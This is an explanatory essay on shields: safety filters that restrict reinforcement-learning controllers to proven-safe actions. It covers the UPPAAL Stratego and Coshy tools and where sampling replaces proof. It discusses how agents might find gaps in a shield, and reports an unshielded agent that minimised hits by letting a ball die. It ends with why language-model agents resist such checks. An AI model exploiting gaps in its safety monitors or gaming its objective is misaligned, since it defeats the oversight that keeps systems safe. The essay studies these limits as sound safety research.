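# What Peter Gjøl Jensen's shields and formal guarantees can and cannot offer

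## How a shield makes a learned controller safe

Peter Gjøl Jensen is an associate professor of computer science at Aalborg University in Denmark. According to Witten's *Hot idea* (2025), Jensen also founded CEDAR, a company whose software shifts heat pump use to hours when electricity is cheap. Jensen's profile on the conference site Researchr lists formal methods, reinforcement learning and distributed systems as research interests. Jensen and colleagues at Aalborg wrote the papers that introduced UPPAAL Stratego (2015) and UPPAAL Coshy (2025). Both belong to the UPPAAL family of tools, which engineers use to model systems where timing matters and to prove properties of those models.

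Stratego and Coshy both produce controllers, programs that observe a system at intervals (a car in traffic, say, or a pump) and pick the next action. Learning algorithms are good at finding controllers that do well on average, but those controllers may still crash occasionally. Both tools therefore first use a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, to compute which actions are safe in each state. The learning algorithm then chooses only among those. A strategy (machine-learning researchers call it a "policy") is a rule for which action or actions a controller may take in each state. A shield is a strategy that allows every action considered safe in each state and blocks the others.

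"Safe" here means only that the system never leaves a set of allowed states, which is called a safety property. An example is the set of states in which a car is more than five metres behind the one in front. "Drive considerately" would first have to be defined as a set of states.

### Why a penalty is not enough

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each step the algorithm observes the state and picks an action, the system moves to a new state, and the algorithm receives a reward or cost. Over many runs it shifts towards actions that led to a higher total reward or a lower total cost. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with given probabilities. The goal is the best total on average.

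Penalties can discourage a learned controller from unsafe acts without making it safe. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) showed this with a bouncing ball in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. Every tenth of a second, the controller either hits the ball or leaves it alone, and a hit has an effect only when the ball is at least four metres up. Each bounce takes away a random 3 to 15 percent of the ball's speed. The penalty is 1 for a hit and 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest. Stratego's learning algorithm found a strategy that needs about 48 hits in two minutes, which is close to the best possible, but the strategy was still not safe.

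Suppose the ball dies in one run out of a thousand, and this adds an average penalty of one unit per run, the same as a single hit. If taking the risk saves more than one hit per run, the risky strategy is better by the measure the designers chose. A larger penalty raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. A failure too rare to appear in the training runs also adds nothing to the totals, however large its penalty. And a heavy penalty can worsen ordinary performance, so the controller may end up neither safe nor efficient.

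### The origin of shielding

The word "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed attaching a small component to circuits too complex to verify, to watch their output and correct it. Their example is a traffic light controller where a highway meets a farm road. The full program may depend on sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but only a few rules are critical: the two roads must never both have a green light, both must have a red light when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not switch directly from one road to the other. A component that always showed two reds would obey all of these rules but be useless. Bloem and colleagues therefore required minimum interference as well as correctness. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only when it must and as little as it can.

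Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to learning. They stress that a shield must rule out unsafe states and also every state from which an unsafe one can no longer be avoided. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. Another of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once switched, must keep its setting for at least three seconds. Inflow can reach 2 litres a second while outflow is zero. Their shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 more.

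Stratego restricted a learner to safe actions in 2015, two years before Alshiekh and colleagues published, though Jensen and colleagues did not coin the term "shield".

### The Stratego workflow

*Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) combined three existing techniques in one tool: solving games, learning from simulation, and estimating by simulation. A cruise-control example in UPPAAL's *Stratego Examples and Use Cases* applies them in that order. One car, Ego, follows another, Front. Once a second each car picks an acceleration, and the distance between them must stay above 5. The model also includes a running cost and probabilities for Front's behaviour. If Ego drives at random, the chance of a crash within 100 seconds is about 85 percent.

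Stratego first removes the probabilities and the cost from the model. This leaves a safety game, a two-player game in which the controller picks actions and the environment picks the worst possible outcome. Front is now an adversary that may brake at the worst moment, however unlikely that is. Everything that could happen in the original model can still happen in the game, and a guarantee for every possible run doesn't depend on how often each outcome occurs.

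UPPAAL Tiga, an older tool in the same family, then solves the game and returns the most permissive safe strategy, which allows the largest set of actions in every state. This strategy exists because safe strategies can be merged. If two strategies each keep the system inside the allowed set, a controller can switch between them at any state that both cover, because either one leads only to states from which the system can stay safe.

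*On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) shows with a small example that permissiveness matters a good deal for cost. A job has a first step of random length, up to 100 time units, after which the controller chooses among three ways to finish. With no deadline, the lowest-cost choice averages 160. Under a deadline of 210, Tiga's quickest answer is a single strategy that always takes the slow-starting but predictable option, at an average cost of 380. The most permissive strategy also allows the lower-cost options whenever the first step ended early enough, and choosing the lowest-cost permitted option each time reduces the average to 204. Most of the increase from 160 to 380 therefore came from committing too early to one way of meeting the deadline.

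The controller then learns, choosing only among the permitted actions. Jensen had worked on this part in his master's thesis with Jakob Haahr Taankvist, *Learning Optimal Scheduling for Time Uncertain Settings* (2014). The procedure in the 2014 paper first chooses at random among the permitted actions. It simulates a batch of runs, keeps the lowest-cost ones, and shifts the probabilities towards the choices made in them. If several rounds bring no improvement, it restarts, which helps it escape dead ends. At the end it fixes one action for each state.

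In the cruise-control case, the safe strategy alone allowed Ego to stay where it was or even reverse, since both were safe. Learning to minimize the accumulated distance to Front under that strategy cut the average distance from 138 to 24.

The learned strategy keeps the safety guarantee because it only takes actions that the safe strategy permits. Each of its runs is therefore also a run of the safe strategy, and all of those are safe. This holds for any learning algorithm. If the algorithm learns badly or stops too early, the strategy will do worse on the objective it was trained to optimize, but it will still be safe.

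The last step is statistical model checking, which estimates how often a property holds by running many simulations of the model. Here it mainly measures performance. Another of UPPAAL's examples shows how it differs from proof. A traveller must arrive within 60 minutes by bicycle, car or train. A strategy learned for speed alone averages 15.4 minutes but meets the deadline only about 94 percent of the time. A proved strategy always meets it and averages 33 minutes. Learning under the proved strategy reduces the average to 22.4 minutes. For that last strategy, simulation can show only that the chance of arriving on time exceeds 99 percent, and the certainty that the traveller will always arrive on time comes from analysing the game.

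The cruise-control proof uses a game in which the distance between the two cars is a whole number, updated once a second. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Munich and Aalborg that Jensen did not co-write, applies a stricter numerical method to the same two cars and extends the distance guarantee to the times between updates.

### Clocks and grids

Tiga can find exact solutions to its games because they are timed games, which are safety games whose states include clocks. All clocks advance at the same rate, and the rules compare them only with whole numbers. The infinitely many possible clock readings therefore fall into finitely many groups, and the game behaves the same way for every reading in a group. This makes the infinite game equivalent to a finite one.

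The bouncing ball, by contrast, is a hybrid system, one that changes both continuously and in jumps. Its height and speed follow differential equations, and its speed reverses suddenly at each bounce. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can decide which states are reachable from which. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) instead use a grid to divide the state space into finitely many cells. For the ball, a cell is a small range of heights combined with a small range of speeds. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) later built this method into the UPPAAL software, as described in *UPPAAL COSHY*.

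The game on this grid needs a transition relation, a record of which cells the system can reach from which cell under which action. Write C →ₐ C′ if action a can lead from at least one state in cell C to at least one state in cell C′. One such pair of states is enough, however improbable the step. Let φ be the set of allowed states. The safe cells are then the largest set S that satisfies

S = { C inside φ : for some action a, every C′ with C →ₐ C′ belongs to S }.

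The definition is circular, since S appears on both sides, and mathematicians call a solution of such an equation a fixed point. "Largest" is doing real work in it, because the empty set satisfies the equation too. To find the largest solution, a program starts with all cells that lie wholly inside φ and deletes each one that has no action guaranteed to stay within the current set. Every deletion can rob other cells of their last safe action, so the program repeats the pass until nothing changes. With finitely many cells it must stop. The shield follows directly:

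shield(C) = { a : every C′ with C →ₐ C′ belongs to S }.

This example uses a tank small enough that we can work through the procedure by hand. In each round, the pump adds 3 units of water or none, and demand then removes 1 or 2. The level must stay between 1 and 5, and each level is its own cell.

| Level | Pump on leads to | Pump off leads to | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or below | on |
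| 2 | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 | on |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 | on or off |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 | off |
| 5 | 6 or 7 | 3 or 4 | off |

Every level has at least one action that keeps the water within bounds whatever the demand, so the first pass deletes nothing and all five levels are safe. The learner can choose only at level 3, where it might, for instance, wait for cheaper electricity.

If the allowed levels run only from 1 to 3, no shield exists. At level 2, switching the pump on may give 4 and leaving it off may give 0, so the first pass deletes level 2. Level 1 survives that pass because "on" leads to 2 or 3, and level 3 survives because "off" leads to 1 or 2. Both choices can lead to level 2, so the second pass deletes levels 1 and 3, which leaves S empty. No amount of training would help with this tank, and the designer learns this before training starts.

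Coarser cells similarly reduce the controller's freedom. In the original tank with levels 1 to 5, grouping the levels in pairs gives the cells 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The last cell contains the forbidden level 6, so the program must discard all of it, including level 5. The shield then allows only "on" in the lowest cell and only "off" in the middle one, which is still safe but leaves the controller no choices to learn.

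### Why the guarantee carries over

Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper states that a strategy that is safe in the game on the grid's cells gives a controller that is safe in the original model. The controller looks up the cell that contains the current state and takes an action that the strategy permits there.

Suppose the current state lies in a safe cell C, and the controller takes an action a that the shield permits. The system moves to a state in some cell C′. A complete transition relation includes every possible move, so it contains C →ₐ C′. The shield permits a in C only if every cell the relation allows as a result is safe, so C′ is safe. This means that C′ lies inside φ and has at least one permitted action. If the starting cell is safe, the same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system stays inside φ and the controller always has a permitted action.

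The theorem requires the record to be complete. A missing entry can break the proof, while extra entries don't affect safety but may make the shield stricter than necessary. If the record for the tank lacked the step from level 2 to level 0, perhaps because nobody had seen a demand of 2 at that level, the computation would allow "off" at level 2, and the first large demand would empty the tank. Both grid papers fill in the record by simulation, which can miss steps. The theorem also covers only the model, and only the moments at which the controller acts, which for the ball is every tenth of a second.

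### Shielding before or after training

A designer can apply a finished shield at two points. A pre-shield is active during learning, so the algorithm trains on safe actions only. A post-shield leaves the training alone and corrects the finished strategy whenever it picks a blocked action. (Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a shield placed after the learner, but theirs can work during training as well.)

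The 2023 paper compares pre-shielding and post-shielding with plain penalties on five models, which are a random walk against a deadline, the bouncing ball, cruise control, and two industrial examples, a voltage converter and an oil pump. The penalties for a violation were 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. Brorholt and colleagues repeated each training 10 times and evaluated each result on 1,000 runs. Without a shield, low penalties produced the controllers that did best on the performance objective, but these broke the safety property. Higher penalties reduced the violations but gave no guarantee against them. Pre-shielded controllers did better than post-shielded ones.

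In the cruise-control example, the average cost was 11,371 with a post-shield that picked at random among the safe actions whenever it had to step in. With a pre-shield it was 6,912, or 39 percent less. Brorholt and colleagues tried to improve the post-shield by changing how it chose its corrections. Choosing them to minimise cost reduced the cost only to 10,768, while the number of interventions rose from 13.5 to 17.4. The cost rose to 11,791 when the corrections were chosen to minimise interventions, and to 11,493 when they followed the learner's own ranking of the actions.

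They explain that a post-shielded controller has learned a plan that may rely on unsafe moves. When the shield blocks such a move, the car ends up in a situation the plan was not made for, and choosing a better move at that moment helps little. A pre-shielded controller has optimised within the shield's limits from the start. For the ball, its strategy was also simpler and training converged faster, because it spent no effort on regions that the shield closes off. The 39 percent figure comes from one model trained with a penalty of only 10, which did little to discourage unsafe plans in the unshielded learner, so the gap may well be smaller elsewhere.

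Alshiekh and colleagues point out that correcting afterwards has one practical advantage. It works on a controller that has already been trained, and the controller needs no information about the shield.

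## Where simulation replaces proof

Theorem 1 requires a complete transition relation, which someone has to derive from the system's equations. For the bouncing ball, one entry records whether a ball left alone until the next decision can get from some height and speed in cell C to cell C′, possibly bouncing on the way. A cell contains infinitely many starting points, so testing them one by one can never rule out a transition.

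The ball's motion follows polynomials, and a general method can answer such questions about polynomials. But its running time can grow doubly exponentially (like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ), which soon makes it useless in practice. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022), a master's thesis that Jensen co-supervised, solved the problem for a ball in free flight but not for one that might hit the ground. The mathematics software Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer. If a model's equations contain sines or cosines, the question can become undecidable, meaning no program answers it correctly in every case.

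A program can approximate the set of reachable states in two ways. It can compute a set that is certain to contain every reachable state but may also contain others. Or it can simulate the system from selected points and record where each one leads. If the simulator is accurate, every recorded step is real, but some real steps may be missing.

### Sampling each cell

Brorholt and colleagues call Algorithm 1 in the 2023 paper the "barbaric method", a name they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler. For each cell and each action, the algorithm places n evenly spaced points along every dimension, so a cell with k variables gets nᵏ points. The ball has two variables, height and speed, so n = 4 gives 16 points per cell. The algorithm applies the action at each point, simulates one control period, and records the cell where the simulation ends.

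One simulation shows only one outcome of a random effect. To account for the others, the designer can sample the random quantity as another dimension, or use its worst value if that is known. For the ball, the worst value is the largest loss of speed at a bounce.

Missing entries can even produce a shield where none exists. In the small tank with levels 1 to 3, the pump adds 3 units or none, and demand removes 1 or 2. This false shield appears if the simulations never draw a demand of 2.

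| Level | Recorded with pump on | Recorded with pump off | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | on |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | off |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | off |

The program now keeps all three levels and returns a shield that requires the pump to stay off at level 2. The first demand of 2 at that level empties the tank, and the output contains no sign of the mistake.

A missing entry can only remove a reason to delete a cell or block an action. A sampled shield therefore allows every action that the exact shield on the same grid allows, and possibly more.

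Many missing entries are harmless, however, because a cell that the samples miss usually lies next to one they found, and neighbouring cells are mostly both safe or both unsafe. To see how many entries were missing for the ball, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states, took a random action in each, and checked whether the record contained the resulting step. With n = 3 and cells no larger than 1 on each side, the record contained more than 99 percent of these steps.

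We can learn little about safety from that figure alone. A two-minute run has 1,200 decisions, so even a 1 percent error rate could mean about a dozen unrecorded steps per run. Their effect on safety depends on how many of them change the shield. Brorholt compared a shield built from 16 points per cell with one built from 256, and they differed in only 88 of 520,000 cells. The extra points made the shield stricter, as expected. But those 88 cells could still matter a lot if the controller often passes through one of them.

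### Nineteen minutes or 41 hours

For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues also built a shield for the ball with JuliaReach, a tool that computes sets enclosing every state a system can reach. JuliaReach divides each control period into many small time steps, and must do so for every combination of cell and action. The table gives some of their results. The cell size γ is the length of a cell's side, and halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the number of cells from 900,000 to 3.6 million.

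| Cell size γ | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling, n = 16 | 11 min 3 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling, n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling, n = 4 | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
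| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

JuliaReach took about 130 times as long as sampling with n = 4 on the same grid. With cells of 0.02, it could not prove that any safe strategy existed. The ball is a fairly easy case for JuliaReach because its equations of motion are linear. The gap would probably be wider for many other systems.

The two shields largely agree, though the proved shield from JuliaReach is slightly stricter. This is useful evidence for the sampled shield, because any failure under it must involve an action that the proved shield blocks, which can happen in only a few places. But a designer can make this comparison only after spending the 41 hours that sampling was meant to save.

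Human effort can also replace computing time. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a framework in which experts specify a shield for a hybrid system and use theorem proving to show that it is safe. While running, the shield can adapt to what the agent learns about unknown quantities. Because that learning is statistical, the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

### When more samples remove the shield

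The voltage converter raises 10 volts to 15, and its output must stay within half a volt of the target. With cells of 0.05, Brorholt and colleagues obtained a shield in 41 seconds using n = 2. With n = 3 or n = 4, the program classified the starting state as unsafe, so there was no usable shield.

The stricter answer is correct for that grid. Every sampled entry is a real step, so if the entries found with n = 3 are enough to delete the starting cell, the complete relation would delete it too. The shield from n = 2 exists only because the sampling missed some entries.

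Even so, the tests found no unsafe run under that shield. Both results can be right, because the grid treats all states in a cell alike. It may therefore contain an impossible path to failure that enters a cell at one point and continues from another. The shield may well be safe in the model, but Theorem 1 doesn't support that conclusion. With cells of 0.02, all three values of n gave a shield. If a shield vanishes when n is raised, that is a sign that the grid is too coarse.

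### What zero failures prove

"No unsafe run found" in these experiments means none in a million simulated runs. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing N runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ᴺ. According to UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, the software uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives exact intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. A 99 percent interval allows a 1 percent risk of error, half of it on each side, so after N clean runs the upper limit for p solves

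(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.005, which gives p ≈ 5.3 / N.

For 10,000 clean runs the limit is 0.00053, the figure that Brorholt and colleagues report for a ball controller trained under a Coshy shield. For a million it is 0.0000053, so at least 99.9995 percent of runs are safe. The 2023 preprint gives that percentage for the converter, the cruise control and the oil pump, but 99.9999 percent for the ball. Supporting the higher figure would take about 5.3 million clean runs, so 99.9995 is the one to rely on. A caption in the Coshy paper mistakenly understates safety, giving 99.47 percent where 10,000 clean runs support 99.947.

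These limits are easier to understand in terms of operating time. A ball kept in play for a year would go through about 263,000 two-minute runs. It would die about 1.4 times a year at the upper limit from a million clean tests, and about 139 times at the limit from 10,000. The true rates may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

Budde and colleagues (2025) describe the results of a sound statistical model checker as "probably approximately correct". The checker reports an interval with a stated width and a stated chance of missing the true value. More runs can shrink both, but they cannot prove that failure is impossible.

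### Would a trained agent find the gaps?

The failure rate also depends on the agent. In the million-run tests, the agent picked actions at random, and the shield replaced any that it blocked. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely most of the time, and so would seldom pick actions that the shield blocks.

That is a sensible reason, but random play can miss gaps too. If a random agent reaches a gap once in ten million runs, a million test runs would miss it about 90 percent of the time. A trained agent might reach the same gap in every run if the optimal way of running the system leads through it.

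The ball model contains an incentive of this sort, since the agent is penalised for each hit and no more hits are required once the ball is dead. When Brorholt and colleagues trained an agent in Coshy to minimise hits, with no shield and no penalty for failure, it never hit the ball, and all 10,000 test runs were unsafe. They then trained an agent for the same objective under a shield. Getting past the shield would presumably have saved it hits, yet it averaged 34.6 hits per run and none of its 10,000 runs failed. Brorholt had earlier tested a "layabout" agent that never chose to hit, so the shield had to force every hit. The ball stayed alive, but with about 69 hits per run, nearly twice as many as agents trained under the shield needed.

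I would be too quick to conclude from this that no gaps exist.

Training also relies on simulation, so a learner can't learn to seek out a gap in the shield that never appears in its training runs, though it may still reach one later by chance. A harsher test would reward an agent for breaking the shield, but neither grid paper reports such a test. All of these agents ran in the same model used to compute the shield, so the tests couldn't expose errors in that model.

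### Sampling any UPPAAL model

For the 2023 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues wrote the sampling code for each model by hand. Coshy has to handle any model an engineer writes in UPPAAL, which required some compromises.

The most important place where simulation replaces proof is in the handling of chance. Detecting random behaviour automatically proved difficult, so Coshy lets the simulator draw random values and repeats each simulation m times instead of looking for the worst case. Brorholt and colleagues used m = 1 for the ball and m = 20 for the converter and the random walk. This approach also works for distributions with no upper limit, but it finds rare outcomes only by luck. With two variables, n = 3 and m = 20 give 180 simulations per cell and action. If an outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each simulation, all 180 will miss it about 84 percent of the time. The safety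 game was supposed to cover every possible outcome, however unlikely, but with this approach the less likely an outcome is, the more likely it is to be missed.

Coshy also uses samples to decide whether a cell lies inside the safety property. If the model marks failure with a location (a named discrete state, such as "Stop" for a dead ball), checking one point per cell gives the exact answer. If the property concerns a continuous variable, the samples may miss a forbidden strip narrower than the gap between them.

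Users can leave variables out of the grid to save computation, and Coshy then sets them to their initial values in every simulation. This is harmless for the ball, because the hit counter has no effect on safety and the clock that times the player's decisions is always zero when a decision is due. But UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* warns that leaving out state variables may produce an invalid strategy. For example, a water tank's outflow might vary with the time of day. If the user omits the time and the model starts at night, Coshy will simulate only the night-time outflow and may return a shield that fails every morning. Statistical model checking would probably detect the failure, because it simulates the full model with the clock running.

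The grid also has limits, and a falling ball can exceed its maximum speed. Coshy sends every step beyond the grid to a single dummy cell that the system never leaves. By default it reports an error, but the user can instead declare the dummy cell safe or unsafe, or have Coshy determine which it is by sampling states outside the grid. Declaring it unsafe gives a shield that prevents hitting a ball that is already moving fast. Declaring it safe allows more actions, but assumes that nothing can go wrong outside the grid or on the way back in. That assumption is plausible for the ball, since a very fast ball is in no danger of stopping, but it would be a serious mistake for a tank about to overflow.

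### Between two decisions

In both grid papers, a run lists only the states in which the controller chooses an action, and it is safe if all of those states are allowed. Algorithm 1 likewise records only where each simulation ends. Brorholt notes that the ball may therefore pass through an unsafe cell between two actions, as long as it doesn't end up in one.

Suppose the rule were that the ball must never touch the ground. A ball that is 20 centimetres up and falling at 5 metres per second at one decision lands about 0.04 seconds later. By the next decision, 0.1 seconds after the first, it has bounced back to between 26 and 30 centimetres. The program would count the step as safe because both recorded states obey the rule.

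The same can happen in Coshy, which simulates until the controller's next choice and checks the state there. In the documentation's example, a tank's level must stay above 0 and below 10. If the level could pass 10 and drop back before the next choice, the shield computation would not detect this. A statistical query might detect it, because it covers the whole simulated run up to a time limit, as UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* explains.

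The designer can fix this in the model by adding a location that the system enters as soon as it breaks the rule and never leaves. In Coshy's ball model, this location is called Stop. A ball that bounces too slowly goes there at once and is still there at the next decision, so any simulation in which this happens leads to a cell that the program already counts as unsafe.

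## From a few variables to large learned systems

Coshy needs a cell for every combination of values, so each added variable multiplies the size of the grid. Brorholt and colleagues divide the ball's speed into 1,300 steps and its height into 550. The Stop location doubles the grid, because the ball can be either in the air or stopped, which gives 1,300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells. Ten variables with 100 steps each would need 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ cells, and at one byte per cell the shield would fill 100 million terabytes.

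The number of simulations per cell also grows with the number of variables. With three sample points per variable (n = 3), each cell needs 9 simulations per action for the ball, but 59,049 for a system with ten variables. Coshy ran at most 26 million simulations for the ball and produced the shield in 218 seconds. At the same rate, the ten-variable system would take trillions of years.

The 2023 experiments show the effect on a much smaller scale. The table gives the time Brorholt and colleagues needed for three of their models with n = 4, on the finest grid they tried for each.

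| Model | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 3.6 million | 19 min |
| Voltage converter | 7.0 million | 1 h 19 min |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 5 h 23 min |

The oil pump has the smallest grid of the three but the most variables, and it took by far the longest. Going from n = 2 to n = 4 on that grid raised the time tenfold, from 32 minutes to 5 hours 23 minutes. For the ball, the same change added only about two minutes. A coarser grid for the oil pump took 3 minutes but gave no usable shield.

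### Compressing the finished shield

Neighbouring cells in a finished shield usually allow the same actions. Brorholt and colleagues wrote CAAP, a companion program for Coshy, to merge such cells into larger boxes called regions. It starts from one cell and extends the box in one direction at a time. It stops extending in a direction if the box would take in a cell with different allowed actions, overlap a finished region, or cut an older region into a shape that is no longer a box. The result is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons (such as whether the speed is below 3) that ends in a list of allowed actions.

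CAAP reduced the ball's 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds, and the voltage converter's 136,800 cells to 571 regions. The compressed shield allows the same actions as the original in every state, so it is just as safe, and it can fit on a small device inside a machine. But CAAP needs the whole grid as its input, so it doesn't reduce the 218 seconds Coshy took to compute the ball's shield, and it can't help when a grid is too large to compute.

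### Choosing better coordinates

Grid lines run parallel to the axes, but most systems move along curves. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024), which Jensen did not co-write, shows how much this mismatch can matter. In its simplest example, a point circles a round obstacle at the centre of a plane. The point never gets closer to the obstacle, so every starting position outside it is safe. On a grid of squares with side 1, however, some squares contain a position from which the point moves into a square that touches the obstacle. The program deletes those squares, then the ones that lead to them, until none are left. If the grid instead uses the angle and the distance from the centre, the program has nothing further to delete, because the point's distance never changes.

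For the ball, the useful quantity is mechanical energy. With height p, speed v and a mass of 1, it is

E = 9.81p + v²/2.

The ball's energy changes only when it bounces or the player hits it. A grid over energy and speed needs 650 cells, compared with 520,000 for the grid over height and speed. The program converts each sample back to height and speed, simulates it as before, and converts the outcome to energy again. Theorem 1 still applies, and it still requires the transition relation to be complete.

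The new shield took 1.3 seconds to compute. Brorholt and colleagues compare this with the 19 minutes of the 2023 paper, but that time was for the grid with 3.6 million cells. A grid of 900,000 cells took 2 minutes 14 seconds, so the speedup is probably closer to a hundredfold than a thousandfold. In Coshy, the same change of coordinates cut the ball's grid from 1,430,000 cells to 1,300 and computing time from 218 seconds to 5. CAAP then reduced the 1,300 cells to 79 regions.

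Someone has to find the right coordinates, and coordinates that are almost right can be useless. With a grid over energy and height, for example, the program deletes every cell, because energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

The paper's hardest case is a pole balancing on a moving cart. The model has four variables, but the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so Brorholt and colleagues left those two out. At 30 steps per variable, this cut the grid from 810,000 cells to 900. They knew of no constant quantity like energy for the pole, so they ran three passes of the deletion procedure on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the edge of the surviving region, and used the offset from that curve as a new coordinate. This reduced the grid only from 900 cells to 400. All three of the paper's test systems kept two variables after the transformation,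 so adding a variable would still multiply the number of cells as before.

### One shield per agent

In a row of ten cars, the state consists of ten speeds and nine distances, far too many for one grid. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, also written without Jensen, compute a separate shield for each car. Each shield needs only three variables: the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. The front car can drive in any way, and every distance must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

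Without assumptions about the other cars, no shield exists for any car with another behind it, because a car can't stop the one behind from hitting it. In this model a crash brings both cars to a standstill, and the damaged car then can't keep a safe distance from the one in front. Brorholt and colleagues solve the problem with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for one component may rely on what another component guarantees. The shield of the rearmost car guarantees that it never hits the next one. The proof for the next car's shield may rely on this guarantee, and so on up the row. If two cars each relied on the other's guarantee, the argument would be circular and its conclusion could be false.

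With three cars, they stopped computing a single joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 percent complete. When they cut the maximum distance from 200 metres to 50, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, the shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and because the cars are alike, all nine controlled cars in a row of ten can use it. In a second test, on a chemical plant with ten connected production units, the separate shields took less than a second to compute.

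This is the only one of the three methods that reduces the exponent, but it works only if each agent's safety depends on a few variables. The computation needed for each shield still grows exponentially with the number of variables its agent observes. People also have to supply the guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art", and both test systems have finitely many states from the start. Separate shields can also be stricter than a joint one, because the cars can't coordinate manoeuvres that are safe only when made together.

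In the car example, the best unshielded agents, trained with a standard method for multiple agents, had a cost of 16,854, compared with 26,435 for the shielded cars. The unshielded agents achieved the lower cost by driving very close together, which risked a crash.

### Learning first and checking afterwards

In *Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems*, Gu, Jensen and colleagues (2022) reverse the order of work. Their method, MoCReL, learns a complete plan before testing it with a model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a model. The paper credits Jensen with software, resources and editing.

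Checking a finished plan takes less work than computing a shield, because at each of the controller's decisions the checker follows only the plan's highest-scoring actions. It must still follow everything the environment might do. If the check fails because the plan doesn't cover some situation, MoCReL learns from more simulated runs.

The test case comes from Volvo Construction Equipment. In a quarry, autonomous wheel loaders dig up stones and trucks carry them to crushers. Driving and loading take uncertain amounts of time, some jobs need two vehicles at once, and in some versions the vehicles must recharge before they run out of power. The plan must guarantee that the vehicles eventually move the required amount of stone, whatever the delays.

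An earlier method based purely on search could handle at most four vehicles, and only if every task took a fixed time. MoCReL handled up to six vehicles, and 41 of the 50 cases passed the check. In the cases the paper lists, learning took between 14 seconds and almost five hours.

The checker also marks every entry of the plan that it uses, and MoCReL deletes the rest. Deleting these entries is harmless because the proof doesn't use them. In the best case, this reduced a plan from 103 megabytes to 0.05 megabytes. Another plan went from almost 78,000 rows to fewer than 50, which is short enough for an engineer to read.

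One of the failures shows that a high success rate in simulation does not guarantee a proof. After a few hundred training runs, the plan reached its goal in more than 97 percent of simulations, but even 100,000 training runs produced no plan that passed the check. Gu and colleagues report that learning becomes inefficient when random simulation rarely reaches the goal, and that extra runs then add little.

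MoCReL's plans also can't depend on clocks or other continuous variables, so the method would not work for the bouncing ball. The proof covers only one plan, so the checker has to start again if the controller learns something new, whereas a shield covers anything a learner does under it.

### Neural networks behind a shield

A shield needs no more computation for a large learner than for a small one, because it does not depend on how the learner chooses among the permitted actions. The ball's 2,972 regions would work equally well for a small table or a neural network with a trillion parameters. The thesis summary on the *Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt* presents this as the main attraction of shielding, because it is extremely difficult to prove directly that a neural network behaves safely.

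In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out that several common algorithms for training neural networks have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. They trained such a network to deliver packages with a drone while avoiding a second drone, which the shield's model treated as actively trying to collide with it. The shielded network never had a collision, even during training. An unshielded network eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many crashes and much more training.

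Only the part of the environment that matters for safety has to be small and well understood. Someone must describe its states, list the actions and what each can lead to, and define which states are bad. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. They also describe a problem that no amount of computing power would solve, which is that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle.

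### Language-model agents

When an agent built on a large language model answers questions or writes and runs programs, its actions are texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so no shield could list the ones it allows. If each token counts as a separate action, there are only 100,000 possible actions, but the state must then include all the text so far, which makes the number of states enormous.

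The agent's environment is also hard to model because it includes files, servers and the people who read what the agent writes. No equations describe how a reader will respond to advice, and no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do. A designer can easily define some bad states, such as a deleted database, but can't simply mark a misleading answer or a hidden flaw in a program as a forbidden state, because these are hard to recognise even after the fact.

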